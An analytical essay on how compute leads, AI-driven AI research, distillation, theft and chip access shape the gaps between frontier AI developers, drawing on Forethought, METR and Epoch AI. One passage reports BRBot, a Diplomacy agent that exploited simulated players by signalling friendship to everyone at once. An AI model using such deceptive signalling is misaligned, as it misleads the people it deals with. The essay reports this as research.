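A company can buy a limited amount of data on how people carry out long tasks. Timothy B. Lee (2026) writes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. A billion dollars would buy up to 125,000 such tasks, if the company could find enough people to do them. OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025, so a company of its size could afford this. But the data would mostly be records of people working alone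 on well-defined projects, and any rival with a billion dollars could buy the same.

Developers could also build simulated people for the model to practise on, which would turn data about human behaviour into data for strategy. This is roughly what Diplodocus did. A company that predicts people better could build better simulations, so a lead in behavioural data could help it produce strategic data.

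The model may learn to exploit flaws in the imitation. Bakhtin and colleagues tested this with BRBot, an agent that had learned the best response to simulated human players. It scored 18 percent in the mixed population, well below Diplodocus. One expert who reviewed its games found that it kept signalling friendship to everybody at once, which real players would have no reason to believe. BRBot did better against people, averaging 23 percent, and its margin of error overlapped with that of Diplodocus. An imperfect imitation is still useful, but better predictions of people don't automatically produce a better strategist.

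A developer could have experts judge decisions instead of waiting for the outcomes, but experts disagree. Three strong Diplomacy players reviewed games without knowing which agent had played. One called the lower-λ version of Diplodocus exceptional, another very strong and the third very weak. Each reviewed different games, which may explain part of the disagreement. Even so, if experts differ this much on a board game with fixed rules, their scores for a ten-year business plan will be very noisy.

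So nobody can get much experience of real strategy quickly, and a small lead in compute doesn't help much. A company that deploys its agents seven weeks earlier sees the results of a one-year plan seven weeks earlier. Its rivals also have to wait a year for their results, so its lead stays at seven weeks.

### Good engineers, poor strategists?

If strategic experience is this scarce, the first AGI might be better at engineering than at strategy. Knight Lee (2024), in *The first AGI may be a good engineer but bad strategist*, argues that a developer can test an engineering design quickly but has to wait years to see whether a long-term decision was wise. Evolution had hundreds of thousands of years to improve human judgement, but it selected less strongly for engineering ability because people could copy a good spear once someone had invented it. People may therefore be close to the practical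 limit in strategy but far from it in engineering.

Seth Herd replied that people learn wisdom by paying attention to stories of others who succeeded or failed, not mainly from their own long experiments, and that an AI can read far more of those stories. Knight Lee agreed but doubted that stories can teach very much, because people pass on the most interesting ones and leave out details that don't suit their beliefs, and a reader needs some judgement to learn the right lesson. He also thought a model might make up for poor intuition by thinking longer.

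The AI Futures Project gives another reason to expect models to learn long-term strategy from shorter tasks. To build Facebook, Mark Zuckerberg had to write software, raise money, hire people and work out what to do next when something changed, but he did not need a separate skill for twenty-year plans. If long plans mostly require shorter-term skills and ways to combine them, a model could learn to carry out a ten-year project without ever practising one.

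Progress in software supports this view. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes 19 programming tasks that would each take a person more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. AI agents had also completed some very well-specified projects that would take a person weeks or months, such as writing a web browser, and developers did not need a billion month-long episodes to achieve this.

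But these tasks come with a clear goal and a way to check the result. *The "Length" of "Horizons"* argues that such benchmarks don't represent even everyday software work. Timothy B. Lee notes that in a real workplace, goals may change and colleagues may disagree about whether someone did a good job. Building a browser from a specification is a long task, but it doesn't involve an opponent.

Tests of judgement in 2026 gave less impressive results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two AI safety proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing. With so few pairs, chance alone moves a score by about five points either way, so 60 percent is weak evidence of any skill. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer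 models scored near chance and one below it, so general progress had not obviously improved this kind of judgement.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. A model that can't recognize better work will have trouble grading its own practice at strategic tasks.

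Neither test involves an opponent, and both rely on the opinions of a small group of experts. They may also understate what models can do when results come back quickly. In Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026), where Claude Opus 5.5 could see each experiment's result, it chose AI experiments more efficiently than human experts. Together, the results fit a moderate version of Knight Lee's view. Judgement seems to transfer from text and short tasks, but it improves more slowly where nobody can check it soon.

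Epoch AI's results also show that compute may be a poor measure of this kind of lead. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tied on its index of benchmarks, but Fable averaged about 82 percent of the standard for Epoch AI's own work, while Astra averaged 65 percent. If that gap comes from better training for open-ended work, it could matter more than having 20 percent more chips. It could also close within months, once the competitor learns what to train for.

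An AI that is poor at strategy could still be dangerous or make its owner powerful. Knight Lee notes that an AI able to build self-replicating machines might need no more strategic skill than a chatbot has. People could also supply the strategy while the AI does the engineering. In that case, a shortage of strategic data would limit the leading team less than it would limit an AI acting alone.

### The two kinds of data compared

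Data for strategic action take up two columns in this table because practicing with an automatic grader has little in common with acting among real people.

| | Data for predicting people | Data for action: automatic grader | Data for action: real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Text, choices and other records that people have already produced | The model's own attempts at games, programs and proofs | Deployed agents' negotiations, business decisions and other work |
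| Cost | Low for public text, higher for interviews and expert work | Mostly compute, plus the design of tasks and graders | Staff time, and real losses when the agent makes a mistake |
| Speed | Immediate, until the records run out | As fast as the chips allow | As fast as other people respond, so months or years for a long plan |
| Openness to rivals | Public text is open to all, but chats and customer records are private | Any rival with similar compute can generate its own | Private, though rivals can deploy their own agents and wait |

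## Whether AI that does AI research widens a lead

AI research is one of the jobs an AI can practise without waiting for results from the outside world. If a model generates an idea for training models better, the developer can test it on its own chips, often within days. If the idea works, the next model is better and may produce further improvements faster. This cycle, called the software feedback loop, needs no new chips.

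The leading team gets the better AI for doing AI research first. Whether that widens its lead depends on how much each improvement helps the team find the next one faster, and on what its rival does in the meantime.

### When progress feeds on itself

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) describes the loop with an equation from the economics of growth. Forethought is a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI. By software it means everything that improves AI except chips, including algorithms, data and the tools built around a model. If *S* is the level of a developer's software, *L* is the amount of research labour and the number of chips is fixed, then

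growth rate of *S* = *k* × *L*^*p* / *S*^β

Here *k* is a constant. The exponent *p* is below 1 because extra researchers duplicate each other's work and have to share the same chips. Dividing by *S*^β makes each improvement take more work as the software gets better, because ideas get harder to find.

If a company doubles its research labour once and then keeps it constant, software improves faster at first, then slows as the easy ideas run out. The returns parameter, *r* = *p*/β, is the number of times software doubles before progress returns to its old pace.

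Once AI does all the research, better software also means more labour, so each doubling of *S* doubles *L*. If *r* is above 1, the next doubling of labour arrives before the last boost has worn off, and progress accelerates. If *r* is below 1, the boost wears off first and progress slows. Each doubling of software takes 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1)) times as long as the one before. With *p* at 0.5, that is 6 percent less time if *r* is 1.2 and 68 percent more if *r* is 0.4.

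Researchers can estimate *r* by comparing how fast software improves with how fast research effort grows. If software efficiency doubles every six months while research effort doubles every year, *r* is 2. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months, which is probably faster than research effort has grown. After adjusting for limited experimental compute and other factors, Forethought puts *r* between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. It thinks progress would probably accelerate, but gives a 40 percent chance that it would not.

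### A one-month head start

Accelerating progress can turn a fixed head start into a growing gap in ability. As an extreme case, suppose a developer's ability is inversely proportional to the time remaining before some date. Each doubling of ability then takes half as long as the one before. The formula implies infinite ability on that date, though in practice some limit would stop the growth earlier.

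If two developers follow this curve one month apart, the leader's relative advantage in capability grows even though the time between them stays the same. When the leader has a year left, its rival has 13 months left, so the leader is 13/12, or about 1.08, times as capable as its rival. With a month left, the leader is twice as capable. With a week left, it is five times as capable, counting a month as four weeks.

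The gap would open much more slowly if each doubling were only 6 percent faster than the last. If progress fades, the gap can even narrow. For example, if ability is proportional to the time since a developer's loop began, a leader two months into its loop is twice as able as a rival that started a month later, but after a year it is only 1.09 times as able.

In all these cases the loop leaves the time lead unchanged, because the rival gets equally good research assistants one month later. To widen that lead, the leader has to get through a given stage faster than the rival later does, and having more chips is one way to do that.

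### What 20 percent more chips adds

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which labour and compute for experiments are equally important. If labour is fixed, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a developer with 20 percent more compute works 9.5 percent faster. It needs slightly less than eleven months to make the software progress that takes its rival twelve.

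Compute might matter less than an exponent of 0.5 implies. The AI Futures Project asked AI researchers how they would manage with a tenth of their compute, and the researchers expected to progress 40 percent more slowly. That implies an exponent of about 0.22, if their answer about a tenfold gap also applies to small gaps.

Compute might also matter more once AI does the research, because chips would then run the researchers as well as the experiments. A team with 20 percent more chips would have 20 percent more of both. If the extra researchers didn't duplicate anyone's work, research would be 20 percent faster, so research speed would scale with compute with an exponent of 1.

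| Compute edge | Months saved in a twelve-month run, exponent 0.22 | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1× | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 1.2× | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 2× | 1.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| 3× | 2.6 | 5.1 | 8.0 |

These savings add to any head start. By the scaling law, a 20 percent edge puts a developer about a month ahead before the loop begins. If the developer saves another month during the loop, it finishes about two months ahead, assuming the rival doesn't rent more chips in the meantime.

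A faster loop gives the extra chips less time to help. If the rival's run takes four months instead of twelve, a 20 percent edge saves about eleven days at the middle exponent. But a team would then make as much progress in eleven days as in a month of the slower run.

### How fast the loop might run

Forethought's forecast begins when an AI company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, giving it 900 times as much research labour. Forethought expects software to then improve between 2 and 32 times as fast as it did from 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8. It also assumes that software will reach its limits after improving by a factor of between a million and 10^16.

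Forethought's simulations give about a 60 percent chance that AI would make more than three years of progress in one year, and about a 40 percent chance that it would do so in four months. They give about a 20 percent chance of more than ten years of progress in one year. Three years of progress at the recent pace took AI from GPT-3.5 to o3, and Forethought equates that much progress with a thousandfold increase in effective compute.

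Some of Forethought's assumptions make its forecast conservative, such as holding the number of chips constant when companies would presumably keep buying them. Forethought also assumes that nobody pauses to test for safety or get legal advice, and that each doubling of effective compute keeps improving AI as much as it has in recent years, which makes the forecast less conservative. Forethought calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and says it has little faith in the exact numbers. How much further software can improve before reaching its limits is especially uncertain.

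In Forethought's model, *r* also falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limit. If *r* starts at 1.2 and the limit is a 10^10-fold improvement away, *r* drops below 1 after five or six doublings. So in the middle of Forethought's range, progress jumps to several times its old pace, accelerates briefly, then gradually slows.

For a company with a small lead, the initial jump in the pace of software progress may matter more than any later acceleration. If software improves eight times as fast as before, a one-month lead is worth eight months of software progress at the old pace, even if *r* is exactly 1.

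### Anthropic's pace in 2026

Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), whose main findings thezvi quotes. METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, progress has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

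Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

Outsiders can't check that figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR warns that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to grade, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Test scores can also accelerate for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of four measures of AI progress since 2023 and linked it to the arrival of reasoning models.

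If AI did double the overall pace, it must have made Anthropic's researchers much more than twice as productive. If better software normally accounts for half of progress and more compute for the other half, doubling the total without buying chips any faster requires software to improve three times as fast. Under Cotra's equal weighting of labour and compute, tripling the pace of software takes nine times the labour. She estimates roughly ten times, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

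Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal polls, where they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers those answers very weak evidence. In a July note, METR (2026) had guessed that a productivity gain of about 3.5 times would be enough to double the pace of research. These estimates differ by a factor of three, so we can't infer from the doubling how productive the researchers have become.

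In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) proposes a different explanation, pointing out that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips for experiments. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. After allowing for the extra chips, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because experiments use a separate share of the company's chips. If Tadepalli is right, the loop is weaker than METR thinks but compute is more important. With his exponent of 0.45, a 20 percent edge in compute saves just under one month in twelve, almost the same as with the square root.

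Anthropic's own measurements cover how much of the work AI does, not how much faster the work goes. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading means Claude completes most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform, but Claude was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

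Anthropic's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before AI coding tools. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the constraint. If AI makes 90 percent of a job ten times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job goes only 5.3 times as fast.

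OpenAI attributes only a smaller part of its own acceleration to automation, but says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models. The two companies measured different things, so both accounts could be correct.

METR studied only Anthropic, so its report provides little evidence about whether AI that does AI research has widened anyone's lead. If Anthropic alone had doubled its pace for a year, it should have gained on its rivals by about a year of progress at the old pace. But OpenAI's best released model scored slightly higher than Anthropic's in September. Unless Anthropic had a very large advantage in its unreleased models, OpenAI must have sped up too.

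### Better experiments with the same chips

A better model could also save compute by choosing experiments more wisely. If it needed half as many experiments to find each improvement, that would help as much as doubling the chips used for experiments, a bigger advantage than most of the compute leads among the five big American developers. But if the rival is a month behind, its model will choose equally well a month later, so this advantage doesn't lengthen the time lead.

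So far, AI agents working alone have had only modest success at improving training methods that people have already optimized. METR measures this with an *expenditure horizon*, the budget above which spending on people buys more improvement than spending on agents.

METR tried the method on the volunteers' NanoGPT contest. It interviewed two prolific contributors and estimated that cutting the training time by another 1 percent takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. It then had agents try to improve on the record from March 2026, spending more than $10,000 in total. Their horizons ranged from zero to $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found only improvements that disappeared when METR tested them again. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real improvements, but these were small compared with what people had achieved.

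METR compares this to picking apples. An agent can reach only some of the fruit, so it does well at first and then runs out, and running it twice doesn't double the gain. If the loop works like this, a company with 20 percent more chips can't get 20 percent more ideas by running more copies of the same agent, and needs a more capable model instead.

METR's results could understate or overstate how useful agents are for AI research. The agents it used were several models behind the best of late 2026, and they worked alone, while a person helped by an agent might have done better. But NanoGPT has a clear score and tests that take little compute, and METR notes that simplifying AI research in this way could make agents look more useful than they are.

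### What could hold the loop back

The most common objection to a rapid feedback loop is that there won't be enough compute for experiments. Forethought's equation lets labour substitute for chips, so adding researchers always helps, though by less each time. But if every idea needs a fixed amount of chip time to test, a company with 900 times the labour will soon have researchers who can't run experiments because no chips are free.

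Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Models that choose their experiments well would need fewer of them. These replies are weaker for methods that work only in very large models, because testing those methods will still use a large share of the chips.

A shortage of chips would slow the loop of AI improving AI and make any intelligence explosion smaller, but it would also make a compute lead more valuable. If experiments were the only constraint, a company with 20 percent more chips would do research 20 percent faster. The Decoder describes a scenario from Anthropic in which AI fully improves itself and only compute limits the pace.

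Training time is another constraint, since a new generation of AI can take months to train. A developer may have to wait for its next model before benefiting from the improvements its current one has found. Forethought expects more efficient training to shorten this delay. The wait was already fairly short at Anthropic by 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company finished training three unreleased models between July and October. With a new model every month or two, a one-month lead is at most one generation.

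Ideas also get harder to find as software improves, and the leader reaches the harder ones first. Suppose the leader's software is 10 percent better than its rival's, *p* is 0.5 and *r* is 1.2. If AI does all the research, the better software gives the leader 10 percent more labour, which speeds its progress by 4.9 percent. Harder ideas slow its progress by about 4 percent, so the leader's software improves less than 1 percent faster than its rival's.

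If people still do most of the research, the leader's better AI adds little research labour, but the leader has to find harder ideas than its rival does. The rival then progresses faster and narrows the capability gap. A small lead may therefore shrink while AI does only part of the research, and start to grow only once AI does nearly all of it.

METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck over the next twelve months in algorithms, data, or compute for training or experiments. It isn't confident in that judgement, since its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and Anthropic redacted the details. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But CSET warns in *When AI Builds AI* that the most extreme scenarios may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

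Rivals can also use AI to improve their AI. Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic is one of several companies pursuing AI that improves itself. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028. If two companies run the same self-improvement loop a month apart, the leader stays only a month ahead.

A one-month lead is also easy to lose. If the leader stops for five weeks to check that its newest model is safe while its rival keeps working, the rival takes the lead. Anthropic similarly thinks that a pause by a single company would simply change who is ahead.

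### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can benefit from its best model without selling it, by keeping it for its own researchers. Rivals then can't use the model in their work or learn from its outputs, so it speeds up only the developer's own research.

In 2026, Anthropic held back a model called Model 2 that scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for Claude Mythos 5, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. He suggests that Model 2 may be specialized for internal work or too dangerous to release, or that Anthropic may have worried that releasing it would accelerate others.

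Exclusive use of such a model could give a company a bigger advantage than a small lead in chips. Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about twice as productive as Mythos 5 had a few months earlier. If that ratio is right and research speed rises with the square root of labour, a company with the internal model works 1.4 times as fast as one with a model like Mythos 5. If research speed also rises with the square root of compute, the slower company would need twice as many chips for experiments to keep up. The ratio comes from the same informal polls that METR considers very weak evidence, so the real advantage may be much smaller.

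The advantage also depends on which models rivals have. OpenAI has unreleased models of its own, so the benefits to these two companies may largely cancel. A developer that depends on models it can buy or download has no such advantage, so it is further behind the leaders than it appears from public test scores.

A company that keeps a model private earns no revenue from it to buy more chips, and the chips that run it for researchers can't serve customers at the same time. A company that depends on sales to finance its next data centre can't hold back its best models forever, but even a delay of a few months is longer than the time lead from 20 percent more compute.

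Private models also make it harder for outsiders to notice that a lead is growing. Anthropic estimated its own acceleration at 1.7-fold excluding the newest unreleased models, while METR estimated it at 1.9-fold including them. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the company's acceleration.

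## How rivals catch up, and how quickly they have done so

Keeping a model private blocks only some of the ways rivals can copy a leader. A way of copying matters for the race only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If both become more efficient by the same factor, a tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold, as Epoch AI points out in its April 2026 analysis of developers with little compute.

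### Ideas, staff and proof that something works

Published ideas help both the leading companies and their rivals. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had made little information public. The leading companies, in turn, can copy the compute-saving methods that the Chinese developer DeepSeek publishes.

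As ideas spread, matching an old model takes less compute. The LessWrong post *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60x per year* gives the high estimate of how fast this happens. One commenter thought that rate was too high but that a threefold yearly reduction was too low. With no new chips, a developer with half the leader's compute would match the leader's present model in two months at the 60-fold rate and in nearly eight months at the threefold rate.

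Some purchases also get cheaper over time. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026), leading companies pay a premium for the newest datasets and practice environments, which suppliers often sell more widely and far more cheaply a few months later. This helps a rival that is far behind, but one only a month behind would lose more by waiting than it saved.

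Researchers who change jobs carry knowledge both to and from the leading companies. Some leave OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral AI, while others leave universities for the companies with the most chips. The leaders pay more, with junior researchers earning about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Between two rich companies, researchers move more evenly in both directions, though one who leaves the leader probably brings more new knowledge than one who joins it.

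Proof that something is possible helps only the teams that haven't done it yet. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the running record. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and several other developers had their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its reasoning model, R1, with 4 × 10^24 operations, about a tenth of a speculative guess at the number used for OpenAI's o1. ChatGPT had a similar effect earlier. *The Imitation Trap*, from the newsletter AI Under Heaven, cites a source who said that without ChatGPT, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars.

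A rival can learn from the leader's success however small the compute gap is. It may already have had the same idea but doubted it, and the leader's success removes that doubt without the rival having to test the idea itself. By then, though, the leader may have started on something else. DeepSeek V3 matched GPT-4o in December 2024, according to SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up*, but OpenAI had released o1-preview three months earlier.

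### Distillation

To distill a stronger model, a developer sends it many questions, records its answers and any visible reasoning, and trains its own model to reproduce them. This can substitute for reinforcement learning and takes less compute, because the model learns from every step of a recorded solution instead of only from a pass/fail grade.

American companies now use more than half of their compute on techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* (October 2026). Followers that distill the leader's models can therefore skip a growing share of the compute. The leader benefits from distillation too, since developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models, as the think tank CNAS (2026) notes.

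In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, as LawAI recounts. In September the company reported more than 180 million messages from five Chinese firms over five months.

Epoch AI's evidence on how much distillation helps is patchy. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. One with 32 billion parameters scored 62 percent on GPQA Diamond, a hard science exam, and one with 1.5 billion scored 34 percent, compared with 72 percent for R1. Distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed to reach the same GPQA score by a factor of several, and the compute needed for the same score on a mathematics test by a factor of a hundred or more.

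Savings are probably smaller when measured across many tests. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training method. Distillation can work with little copied text. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude.

Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation gives a follower a severalfold saving, which would be too little to close a tenfold gap. Distilled models may do well on the tests their makers had in mind but worse elsewhere, and a follower still has to do much of its own reinforcement learning for its model to reason well in unfamiliar settings.

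Others think even this overrates copying. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that text from leading models gives a follower an easy start on reasoning but denies that it is the main driver of Chinese progress. Nathan Lambert, who trains open models, judged the effect of the campaigns Anthropic reported in February "very mixed" in his newsletter Interconnects (*How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*). When Zhipu AI announced a strong coding model in August, he wrote there that its pace was "really not a distillation story" (*GLM-5.3*). Outsiders can't easily settle this because, as Just Security points out, the gain from copying probably depends on the skill copied and on the follower's own ability.

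### Theft and chips

A follower could also steal the leader's parameters, which distillation doesn't provide. It would then have the whole model at once and would need chips only to run it, so theft could erase a lead of any size. In April 2026, according to Security Management, Anthropic was investigating claims that unauthorized users had accessed its Mythos model, which it had shared with only about 40 organizations. Unauthorized use gives a rival much less than a copy would, but the episode suggests that a model is hard to keep private once dozens of organizations can use it.

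Chinese firms narrow the compute gap by buying, renting and smuggling American chips. The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours expects about two thirds of Chinese AI computing power to come from American chips by the end of 2027. In 2026 Chinese firms bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just under the export limits. They also rent banned chips abroad, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia carrying their training data on suitcases full of hard drives, because sending it over the internet could have taken months. As for smuggling, US officials say DeepSeek trained its V4 model on banned Nvidia chips, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

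Renting chips helps Chinese developers because export controls keep them from buying the best ones. It doesn't favor followers in general, since the leader can rent too and can often pay more.

### From a tenfold gap to a twofold one

If copying the leader's model makes a follower's compute go three times as far, a tenfold compute gap effectively shrinks to about 3.3-fold. Copying alone can't put a follower ahead, because the follower learns only what the leader's model can already do. Even a follower with half the leader's compute, which this calculation would put ahead, would have to use the compute it saved to develop its own ideas to get ahead.

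Copying also takes time. Epoch AI's example allows three months for a new training run, during which the leader keeps improving. If the leader also kept its model private for two months before release, the copy arrives five months after the leader had the original. By the scaling law, a developer with half the compute reaches the same level without copying in three to five months. Distilled answers can be used in the last stages of training, which may take only weeks, so copying might still save such a developer a month or two. A rival with 20 percent less compute is about one month behind and would reach the leader's level before the model was released.

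Copying probably shortens a year-long lead to several months but does little to shorten a lead of a few weeks. The exceptions are ways that information spreads before a release, such as a researcher changing jobs or a rumor that some method works.

### How long a model stays on top

GPT-4 held the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that after Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the lead changed 17 times by mid-2026, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. Among later models, OpenAI's o1 held the lead longest, at just over three months.

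These figures are for individual models, and companies stay in the lead longer. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, eight of the 17 changes were OpenAI replacing its own model. Between September 2024 and June 2026, companies other than OpenAI held the record for only 39 days. OpenAI had the most compute at the end of that period by Epoch AI's median estimates, so its long run is consistent with a small compute lead producing a small but steady capability lead, but its early start on reasoning models would explain the run equally well.

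The margins were also small. As of August 2026, the four highest scores in the list lie between 161.1 and 162.5, and each is uncertain by about three points either way. The index has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived, so three points is about two and a half months of progress.

The same list shows how far behind the other developers were. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on July 16 with a score of 157.3, between GPT-5.3 Codex (156.2, February 5) and GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6, March 5). Kimi K3 was therefore 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The lag is a range because developers release models in steps and two scores rarely match exactly. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* discusses this difficulty. The table applies the same method to each developer's highest-scoring model as of mid-August. The expected lags come from the scaling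 law, except Moonshot's, which is an estimate for Chinese developers in general.

| Developer | OpenAI's compute edge, end of 2025 | Lag expected from compute | Best model | Lag observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.46× | 2–3 months | Claude Fable 5 | None (held the record) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.10× | Under 1 month | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 5–6 months |
| Meta | 1.75× | 3–4 months | Muse Spark 1.2 | 6–8 months |
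| SpaceXAI | 2.83× | 5–7 months | Grok 4.6 | 6–8 months |
| Moonshot | Roughly 16× | 13 months | Kimi K3 | 4–5 months |

Google's figure partly reflects timing, since its best score came from a model in its smaller and cheaper Flash line. Even so, compute predicts the order poorly. The follower with by far the fewest chips was closer to the record than Meta or SpaceXAI.

### The gap with China and with open models

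Most measurements of how quickly rivals catch up compare American models with Chinese ones, or closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. The two comparisons overlap because most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Both involve compute gaps of roughly tenfold or more, far larger than the leads at issue here.

Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed US models by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's index, with a range of four to 14 months. In mid-2026 the gap seemed to be closing. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the shortfall on leading benchmarks at 6 percent in June, down from between 10 and 15 percent over the previous year. A month later, Axios covered Kimi K3 under the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

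The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of models' hacking ability. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the best open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. The lag was nearly seven months on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI warns against applying these results to other abilities.

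The average lag across all abilities depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* counts an open-weight model as caught up with an older closed model unless the closed model is significantly better. The lag grows from four months to six if the open model's best-estimate score has to match the closed model's. Epoch AI also gives the average gap as 8 points, which is almost seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

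By late autumn the gap looked wider. In September the best open-weight model was three points behind the leader on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In late November the best Chinese model scored 47, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis changed its tests in between, which accounts for an unknown part of the difference. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* also cites an Epoch AI estimate of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, and suggests Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind.

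The December estimates are less dramatic. 80,000 Hours puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six and a half months across dozens of tests. ChinaTalk puts it at nine months, adding two to Epoch AI's estimate of seven because American companies often hold back their strongest models for months, while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out.

That adjustment points to the main weakness of the whole record, which is that it covers only released models and selected benchmarks. Epoch AI's list doesn't include Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026. Followers can also train specifically for well-known benchmarks. Both problems make followers look closer to the leader than they are. Still, even the public scores gave little support to the repeated announcements that China had caught up. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance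 of AI, notes that evaluations over the past year consistently showed Chinese models behind (*Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*).

### Crowding on a leaderboard

Another measure comes from LM Arena, a website that rates models by having users vote for the better of two models' answers. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, found that between July 2024 and September 2026 the leader's margin over the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53 percent and its margin over the fiftieth by 66 percent. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4-fold, so the gaps didn't shrink only because the same few companies released more models.

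Raman and colleagues also measured how developers catch up in particular categories, such as coding or creative writing. A developer that was 10 points further behind in a category gained 4.8 more points there with its next release. The pattern held for 10 of 12 developers.

The calculation allows for each developer's own usual rate of improvement in each category, so the figure of 4.8 points describes a return toward that developer's normal position, which may be permanently behind the leader. The leader could therefore keep a constant time lead, and the result doesn't show that every release halves the gap until nothing remains.

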